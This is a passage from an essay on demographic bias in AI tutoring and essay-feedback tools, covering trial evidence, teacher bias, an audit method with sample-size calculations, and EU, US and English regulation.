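Suppose a student would lose 0.1 SD if all her feedback were biased, about the size of the smaller expectation effects. If 20% of her feedback comes from a biased tool and her teacher corrects half of it, she loses 0.01 SD, too little for any realistic trial to detect. A student who gets 80% of her feedback from the tool and corrects 10% of it loses 0.07 SD. These inputs are guesses, but they show why the third premise could be false for most students and true for those who rely on AI heavily.

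The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure, so it is a poor guide to one-off decisions. A student may ask a chatbot about university only once, or a school may use a model's score only once to fill an advanced class. If bias in that answer or score changes the decision, it can affect years of learning.

### Who would correct the answers

Teachers who know a student well can resist a misleading description. In one experiment that Raudenbush analysed, researchers gave teachers false test results after the teachers had spent months with their classes. In a survey afterwards, 61% reported that the information hadn't led them to expect any improvement. A teacher who has read five of a student's essays might similarly delete an AI comment about commas and ask about the evidence instead.

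Teachers can catch biased comments only if they see them, and most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots, whose answers go straight to the student. Even a teacher who checks every comment may miss the bias, as the test of behaviour plans showed.

Students have even less evidence to judge by, since each sees only the answers they receive. They also seldom question a tutor. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that students sent Khanmigo and found that 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

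A strong writer who gets only spelling corrections may still notice a flaw in her argument, while a weaker writer may just correct the spelling and hand the essay in. The fourth premise therefore probably holds more often for students who are already behind, and a bias that affected everyone equally could still widen the gap between them and stronger students.

### Bias in human teachers

So far this section has compared a biased tool with a fair one, but the people it might replace or assist are biased too. Hill and Jones review much of the evidence. In Britain, teachers were more likely to underestimate Black pupils than White ones, even after researchers controlled for poverty and earlier test scores. Dutch teachers who read identical essays expected a less academic school career when the name suggested that the pupil was from an ethnic minority. In an experiment in India, teachers discriminated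 against students they believed to be from lower castes. One American study found that teachers expected less of children whose names suggested that their parents were uneducated.

Gender bias in marking can disadvantage boys. Two of the studies that Hill and Jones cite compared marks from teachers who knew the student's identity with marks from people who didn't, and boys did worse when the marker knew who they were.

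Gershenson and Papageorge (2018) report that White teachers in the United States have far lower expectations for Black students than for White students in similar situations. However, Hill and Jones mention earlier work in which the racial difference in expectations disappeared once researchers controlled for past performance. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, since it appears in several countries and in experiments where the work was identical.

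*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that teachers may also soften or leave out criticism for students from marginalised groups, out of concern for the students or for how they themselves appear. Tan and colleagues suspected a similar bias in language models.

A model's bias is easier to find and fix than a teacher's, since anyone with access to the model can run a paired audit, change the instructions and run it again. A school can also withhold a student's name from a model, but it can't make a teacher forget whose essay she is reading. But students change teachers, and next year's may have different prejudices. If every school in a district uses the same model, its bias reaches every class and may follow a student from year to year. Jussim and Harber's finding that expectation effects tend to fade may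 not apply in that case, because it is based on students who changed teachers.

To see whether teachers or models are fairer, researchers would need to give both the same work with the same labels. Two studies of advice come fairly close. Hill and Jones describe an experiment in which school counsellors read transcripts that were identical except for the student's race and gender, and rated Black girls the least prepared for an advanced course. The models that Adamczyk and colleagues tested gave Black girls more ambitious college advice than they gave unlabelled students. The two biases seem to run in opposite directions, but the studies used different cases and questions. The models also gave low-income students much less ambitious advice, so they weren't fairer in general.

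The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared AI-drafted tutoring with human tutoring in a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. After chats in which a model drafted the tutor's messages, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after chats with human tutors alone. Human tutors checked the model's drafts before sending them, so the trial didn't test AI working alone, and 165 students are too few for a good comparison between demographic groups. The trial makes it credible that AI help can be as good as a human tutor's, but not that it is fairer.

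Many students would have no tutor without an AI one. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that their programme cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Suppose an AI tutor adds 0.08 SD for most students but only 0.05 SD for a group that gets worse feedback. The gap grows by 0.03 SD, yet that group still learns more than it would have without the tutor. If the better-off students already had human tutors and gained nothing from the AI, the gap would shrink instead. Whether biased answers lead to more unequal learning therefore depends on who already has help, as well as on the model.

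### What trials of AI tutoring found

The clearest warning about unequal effects comes from the Maryland trial. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes how Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the AI tutor to their classes. The classes had 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

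The tutor seems to have displaced other work. In sections of the same course, participation in discussions, quizzes and other online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. In the classes with access, students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer course questions.

First-generation students, whose parents didn't complete college, had estimated losses more than twice those of other students. If a quarter of the students were first-generation, an average loss of 0.37 SD would mean losses of about 0.6 SD for them and 0.3 SD for the rest. That would widen the gap by 0.3 SD, several times the effect Hill and Jones found for an expectation one level lower.

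Liu and colleagues tested the effect of access to a tutor, not of bias in its replies, so their result does not show that biased answers hurt first-generation students. The same result could have occurred if the tutor had given everyone equally good answers. For example, first-generation students may have lost more from asking instructors fewer questions, because they had nobody at home to ask about college work.

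The difference between the groups is also less certain than the overall loss. The team compared several groups of students and found little evidence that the effect differed for most of them, so one large difference could be partly due to chance. Only 30 instructors took part, and marking standards affect final grades, so a few strict markers among the 15 with the tutor could have contributed to the drop.

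Other trials found gains, and in some of them the students who started behind gained at least as much as the others. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor called Medly in English secondary schools. For four weeks, students revised a science topic for about half an hour a week, either with Medly or with anything else they liked. Those assigned to Medly scored 0.33 SD higher on a test afterwards. The team also compared students who qualified for the Pupil Premium, extra school funding for disadvantaged children, with the rest.

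Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied 770 students on a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot. An algorithm also picked practice problems of suitable difficulty for a randomly chosen half of them, based largely on their attempts at earlier problems and their conversations with the chatbot. The other half got a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. The students whose problems were picked by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices.

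| Trial | Effect for the less advantaged group | Effect for the others | How often chance alone would produce such a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues | 0.28 SD (Pupil Premium) | 0.35 SD | 70% |
| Chung and colleagues | 0.22 SD (beginners) | 0.01 SD (some experience) | 13% |
| Chung and colleagues | 0.17 SD (less selective schools) | 0.04 SD (more selective schools) | 37% |

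The last column is a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals and p-values. By this calculation, none of these trials shows with much confidence which group gained more. In the Medly trial, 31% of students also never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the group with the tutor.

The Taipei result is still encouraging because it suggests that a tool can help beginners by responding to what they do rather than to a label. However, both groups had a chatbot, so the result shows only the benefit of choosing problems well.

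In the Khanmigo trial, scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between groups of students, but their estimates were only precise enough to rule out large differences. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from practising on Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor itself may have contributed little.

Barshay also reports on a maths tutor called Goblins, available to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. It seemed to appeal to English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to reach with educational software. Liu, who studied this tool too, suspects they liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. The tutor could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But researchers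 did not randomly assign students to use it, so the keener ones might have done better anyway.

### Who relies on chatbots most

Unequal use could widen gaps even if every answer were fair. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* (2026) draws on an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 American teenagers. About six in ten Black or Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, compared with roughly half of White teenagers. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

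The difference by income was larger. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, and the figure was similar in households earning up to $75,000. In households earning more than that, the figure was 7%.

This could be good news if students who lack other help are getting it from chatbots. Black teenagers were more likely than White teenagers to find chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork. But students can find a chatbot helpful without learning more from it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems, then worse on an exam without it. Students who used a version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm, but they did no better than students who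 had no AI.

If heavy chatbot use generally has that effect, it will do the most harm in lower-income households, where heavy use is most common. Bias would then widen a gap that already existed for another reason. Pew's figures can't show that this is happening, because they measure use, not learning, and lower-income teenagers may use chatbots differently from the students in that experiment.

Heavy use also exposes students to more of whatever bias a model has. The students in the rough calculation who got 80% of their feedback from AI are more likely to be poor, so the third premise is more plausible for them than you would conclude from average usage figures.

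### A trial that would test the link

None of these studies links a measured bias to a gap in student outcomes. The audits measured bias in a model's answers but involved no real students. The trials varied which students got a tutor or how the tutor chose problems, but did not vary any bias in its answers.

A trial could do this by varying what the tool knows. Students would write essays as usual and get comments from the same model. For half of them, chosen at random, the prompt would include their real school profile, with details such as English learner status. For the others, it would include only the essay. After a term of drafts and revisions, everyone would write a new essay without AI, and people who didn't know which comments a student had received would mark it. To see how the profiles affected the gap between English learners and their classmates, researchers would calculate:

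effect on the gap = (average without profiles − average with profiles, English learners) − (average without profiles − average with profiles, classmates)

If profiles lowered English learners' scores by 0.12 SD and their classmates' scores by 0.02 SD, the profiles widened the gap by 0.10 SD. Markers could also count the useful criticisms in a sample of the comments, without knowing who received them, to check whether the students who fell behind had received worse feedback.

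Researchers couldn't ethically invent biased comments and give them to children. But they could compare a tool that already uses profiles with a version that doesn't, because students using the original tool would get only what their school was already giving them. Adding a third group that gets ordinary teacher feedback and no AI would test the fifth premise, and letting teachers edit the comments in half of the classes would test the fourth.

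The difficulty is the number of students needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.10 SD change in the gap, the basic trial would need about 12,500 students, half of them English learners, or about 6,300 if an earlier test predicted half of the variation in scores. Detecting a 0.05 SD change would take four times as many. These numbers are large but not unrealistic. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues ran their trial of an AI maths tutor with more than 6,000 students in one Tennessee district, and their software assigned each student to a version at login.

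## Ways to reduce the bias and rules that require it

Schools are buying these tools now, and a trial with thousands of students would take years. In the meantime, a school or company can change a model's input, change the model itself, or check its output. Governments can require some of these measures, but so far they require few.

### Changing what the model receives

The easiest remedy is to leave a student's race, language status and disability out of the prompt. The model then can't respond to those labels, but the writing still contains clues. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o guess whether essay writers were native speakers of English, and between 75% and 87% of its definite answers were right. Because about 90% of the writers were native speakers, these figures are only weak evidence that the model could detect language status from the writing.

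Race seems harder to guess. In an ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-4o read sets of five essays, each set written by students from one of five racial or ethnic groups. The study's counts imply that the models named the right group about a third of the time, compared with a fifth by chance. Leaving out labels therefore weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. A scorer can also mark down a dialect without guessing anything about the writer.

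Withholding a label can also remove information the tool needs, such as the fact that a student is deaf. The school can avoid this by telling the tool what the student needs ("use captioned videos") without including the diagnosis.

The same idea could also apply to feedback. Instead of "English learner", a teacher could write "switches between past and present tense, and has asked for help with evidence". Specific facts reduced the disparities in Adamczyk and colleagues' test of study advice, but it is a guess that they would do the same for essay comments. Writing the descriptions also takes time and lets in the writer's own bias. A phrase like "not a strong writer" may do as much harm as the label it replaced.

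Telling the model to ignore a student's group or dialect is easier still, but it works poorly. GPT-4o only partly followed an instruction to ignore language errors in essays, and there is a simpler explanation for the apparent success of a prompt about African American English. General instructions to be unbiased can also make a model ignore differences that matter. It may work better to give the model the same specific task for every student, such as "comment on the evidence first, then on at most two grammar errors", because a label for the student's group could then change less of the feedback. The *Marked Pedagogies* audit didn't test this kind of instruction.

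### Changing the training

A company that trains its own essay scorer can add training essays from groups with few examples. Real essays are scarce, so Badola and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write artificial ones in the style of examples they were given. The scorer was a small language model trained on 10,875 real essays by American students, 47% of them White. The researchers retrained it with between about 1,200 and 3,000 artificial essays, all imitating students who weren't White. They separated essays for which the model had predicted the race correctly from those for which it had predicted incorrectly.

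They then compared the scorer's marks with human marks on 2,000 other essays. The table shows how much higher the scorer's average was, in standard deviations.

| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, race guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
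| Plus GPT-4, race guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, race guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Plus GPT-4o, race guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Badola and colleagues conclude that the artificial essays help reduce bias, even when the model got the race wrong. The scorer did get closer to the human marks for every group, but the last column shows that it had already favoured hardly any group and that the spread between groups never shrank. The extra essays seem to have corrected a general leniency. Scoring became more accurate for White students by about as much as for everyone else, although none of the new essays imitated White students. The researchers can't explain why the method worked. They also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer, which may make the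 results look better than they should.

Developers can also train a chatbot further, for example by rewarding it for giving equally good answers when only the label changes. This could fix the problem in the model itself, but it may only work for the labels and tasks used in training. Human feedback reduced GPT-3.5's open prejudice but barely changed its hidden prejudice, and training a model to tutor well reduced some gaps in *EduFair-Bench* and widened others. Most schools can't retrain a model, so they can only ask the company what it tested after training.

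### Checking the output

A second model can check feedback for bias before the student sees it. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models*, Zhang and Luo (2025) built a feedback tool from five copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. One scored a student's written reflection, and another, the "Equity Monitor", looked for biased or culturally insensitive phrasing in that assessment and proposed changes. The other three added questions for the student, combined everything into a short comment and checked the result. The process took 33 seconds per reflection and cost about a sixth of a cent at the price of the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

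The researchers tried the tool on reflections from 28 adults on a course about AI. Three trained graders rated the comments 4.2 out of 5 for empathy and 3.8 for how easily a student could act on them. But the researchers didn't run the tool without the Equity Monitor, and they collected no demographic data, so the experiment can't show whether the monitor reduced bias. Instead, they checked fairness by comparing the tool's accuracy on weak and strong reflections. On a scale from 0 to 3, its scores were off by an average of 0.90 points for weak reflections and 0.40 for strong ones. The weak group contained only 12 reflections, but the error is large and affects the students who most need accurate feedback.

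A monitor like this also misses bias in comments that look harmless on their own. "Remember to capitalise 'I'" contains no offensive phrase, and it indicates bias only if the model would have asked about evidence when given the same essay under another label. To detect this, the monitor would have to generate both comments and compare them.

Common Sense Media advises teachers to review AI material for bias before using it, but found that many platforms make it easy to send material to a class without review. Its report also warns, according to Chalkbeat, that novice teachers may rely on the tools more and have less experience to help them catch mistakes.

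Even a careful, experienced teacher sees too few comments to detect bias. Suppose a tool opens with grammar in 60% of its comments to English learners and 40% of those to everyone else. In a class with five English learners, the teacher would expect three to get grammar first, but nearly a third of the time two or fewer will, and the class will show no sign of the pattern. Detecting it reliably requires collecting comments from many classes or testing the tool directly.

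### An audit a district could run

A district could run a useful paired audit without a research department, in six steps.

1. **Find out what the tool sends.** The company should list everything that reaches the model besides the student's text. If that includes school records, the audit should vary those fields. If it doesn't, names and dialect are the things to vary.
2. **Collect real work.** About 300 essays or answers will do, one per student, from several schools and at every level of quality. Staff should remove names and other identifying details.
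3. **Make the pairs.** Each essay goes in twice, with one detail changed, such as "English learner" and "native speaker of English". Both versions should carry a label, and tests of names need many names per group. For dialect, a speaker should rewrite the essay and a second person should check that the meaning is the same.
4. **Repeat some prompts unchanged.** The auditor sends one version of each essay again, in a new chat, to see how much the comments vary by chance. All the runs should use the product students will use and finish within a few days, before an update can change the model.
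5. **Choose the measure in advance.** It could be the mark, or the number of specific suggestions about evidence and reasoning. Two people who can't see the labels should count the suggestions.
6. **Set the decision rule in advance.** The district decides how large a gap it will accept before anyone looks at the results.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the audit needs to find. For a single comparison, the standard formula is:

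pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²

Here d is the average difference within pairs divided by the SD of those differences. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. For a gap of 0.2 SD:

pairs needed = (2.80 ÷ 0.2)² = 14² = 196

The calculation assumes that the essays are independent of one another, which is why each should come from a different student. It also assumes that the 0.2 refers to the spread of the differences. If the district cares about 0.2 of the ordinary spread in marks, it has to convert:

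SD of differences = SD of marks × √(2 × (1 − correlation between the two marks))

If the two marks for each essay have a correlation of 0.8, the SD of the differences is 0.63 times the SD of the marks, so d is 0.32 and 79 pairs are enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the two SDs are equal and the number of pairs needed is again 196.

Testing four labels gives four chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at about 5%, the district can raise the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50, which increases the required sample to 279 essays, each paired under all four labels.

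Extra runs of each prompt help less than extra essays. Suppose random variation in the model's output causes half of the variance in the differences. Averaging four runs of each prompt would then cut the number of essays needed from 196 to 123 but raise the number of comments from 392 to 984.

To decide whether a measured gap is acceptable, the district can calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 ÷ √(number of pairs). With 196 pairs, the margin is 0.14 SD. If the district's limit is 0.2 SD, a gap of 0.05 passes because the whole interval (−0.09 to 0.19) is within the limit. A gap of 0.25 fails because the interval (0.11 to 0.39) excludes zero and extends past the limit. A gap of 0.10 is inconclusive because the interval (−0.04 to 0.24) includes both zero and values above the limit, so the district would need more essays.

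Clearing a tool of bias takes more evidence than detecting bias. A tool with no gap at all would pass this test only 60% of the time with 196 pairs, compared with 87% of the time with 300, so I would treat 196 as the minimum.

The limit of 0.2 SD is a choice, and a district might accept it for comments on drafts but require 0.1 SD for marks that decide who enters an advanced class. The stricter limit would require four times as many pairs.

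### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its high-risk uses include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results steer a student's learning), judging what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An essay scorer clearly counts as high-risk, and a tutor that chooses the next exercise based on a student's answers probably does too. A tool that only writes worksheets probably doesn't. Companies that provide high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and make human oversight possible.

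These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July. The duties for education uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

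The Omnibus also makes audits easier. European law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, which would include schools, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A school could use such data, where strictly necessary, to check whether a scorer treats disabled students differently.

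### Civil-rights law in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools. For decades, the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. A school using an automated scorer that marked down African American English might have faced an investigation on those grounds, even if nobody intended the effect.

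The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed the disparate impact provisions from the department's Title VI regulations on 24 July 2026. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own rules in December 2025. The Education Department argued in its announcement that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation and pushed schools into balancing outcomes by race. Critics object that the Education Department skipped the usual rulemaking process, Education Week (2026) reported.

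The Department of Education will now pursue only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so private lawsuits under that law can't replace the department's enforcement. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect a court challenge and note that state civil-rights laws remain in force.

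It's unclear how the new position applies to a paired audit. If a school passes a student's race to a model and the feedback changes, race has changed how the school's tool treats that student, which is more direct than a disparate impact. But the school may not have known about the change or intended it. A dialect penalty would be even harder to bring under the new rule. Separate federal laws cover sex and disability, and another requires schools to help students overcome language barriers. None of them bars discrimination against students for being poor, although family income produced some of the largest gaps in study advice.

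In a September 2026 opinion piece for The Hechinger Report, Shauna Knox, a former Education Department expert on child exploitation, writes that state laws on AI in schools mostly direct agencies and districts to write their own policies. Oklahoma goes further by requiring educators to review any AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom and by barring the use of AI tools as the main basis for a grade or for a decision to promote a student or hold one back. The limit on grading and promotion decisions reduces the harm a biased score can do, but the review requirement relies on teachers to notice bias that often won't be visible within one class. Knox says that no state requires districts to test for bias.

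### Standards in England

Under the Department for Education's standards in *Generative AI* (2026), suppliers of AI products for schools in England should test each product "with a diverse and realistic range of potential users" and test new versions before release. The standards don't specify a measure of bias or an acceptable gap between groups, so a supplier could meet these testing expectations without running a paired audit.

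Some of the other standards could help indirectly. Products for students should record prompts and responses, which would give auditors data to examine. They should store what a student tells them only if it is directly relevant to learning or needed for monitoring, which limits one way that information about a student's identity reaches the model. They should also avoid flattery, which could reduce empty praise for all students.

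The standards are guidance, but the Equality Act 2010 is binding. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which is close to what American law calls disparate impact, so a British school can still break the law with a neutral practice that puts one racial group at an unjustified disadvantage. Like the American laws, it doesn't protect students from discrimination for being poor.

The government may soon do more to enforce the standards. In November 2026 it announced a certification scheme for educational technology that it will run itself. Lucas reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) that participation may become compulsory if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools and platforms for students with special educational needs, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

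### The chatbot at home

Hardly any of these rules apply to a general chatbot that a student uses at home. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a general-use chatbot doesn't become high-risk when a student asks it about an essay. Its developer has duties that cover general-purpose models, such as documentation, but not the education duties. If a school marks exams with the same chatbot, the Act can treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system.

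Title VI binds organisations that receive federal money, so it applies to the school but not to a company selling subscriptions to families. Oklahoma's rules concern classrooms. California and New York regulate chatbots used at home, but to address dangers other than bias. California requires a chatbot to tell children that they are using AI and remind them to take breaks, and New York requires it to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. England's product standards apply to products for educational settings. The Equality Act covers services to the public, so it might apply to a chatbot used at home, but a family would first have to discover the discrimination.

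### Testing for bias before purchase

Knox argues that any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should have to pass a bias test before it is eligible for a school contract. Most districts already check a product's privacy protections before buying it, and she would add the bias test to that check. An evaluator would run a paired audit with different names, backgrounds and speech patterns, and would also look at which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it tells in full. A tool that failed either part would be ineligible, and tools that passed would be retested while students used them.

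Testing before purchase makes sense because the bias is hard to see afterwards. It appears only in patterns across many students, and the federal government no longer treats such patterns as grounds for action. One of Knox's examples is weak, because an AI grader can give Black students lower average marks than Asian students without being biased. The behaviour plans she cites are better evidence for her proposal.

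Cost is the most common objection. Knox herself says that almost no district has the staff, training or technology for the job, and Mote warned in testimony to the US Senate that unfunded state requirements strain local budgets. With 300 essays, two versions of each and one repeat, the audit described above produces 900 comments, which would cost under $2 to generate at Zhang and Luo's price per reflection. Most of the expense is in reading them, because two readers who each spend two minutes per comment would need 60 hours in total for a single comparison.

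That is too much for every district to spend on every product, but it's a small sum if many districts share the results. The Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, already publishes a checklist for buying AI, as Stateline reported, and a body like that could run the tests too. Districts can also make companies do some of the testing. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) describes a list of information that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, thinks schools should demand before buying, including how the company tested its product.

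Narrow tests are a more serious problem. If companies know which names and labels the evaluator will use, they can train a product to pass without changing the rest of its behaviour. Keeping the essays secret and replacing them regularly would help. But a test of names and dialects in English wouldn't detect wrong answers in Telugu, and a school might stop checking for bias once a product has a certificate. The certificate should therefore list what the evaluator tested. It should also state which fairness standard the evaluator used, because an imperfect tool can't satisfy every standard.

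A company can also replace the model behind its tutor in the middle of a term, which makes the test result out of date. A contract could require notice of such changes and a repeat of the test before students get the new version. Repeating the test takes less work if the evaluator keeps the essays and scoring instructions, but people still have to read the new comments.

Some districts have chosen bans instead. In September 2026, New York City barred students up to eighth grade from using generative AI for a year while it reviews its technology, and Los Angeles blocked it for all students on district devices. Knox objects that a ban takes away useful tools along with harmful ones. It may also send students to chatbots on their own phones. A purchase test that failed nearly every product would have the same effect. I would start by testing the tools that score work, place students in classes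 or write behaviour plans, because a single biased answer can do the most damage there, and use a lighter check for worksheets.
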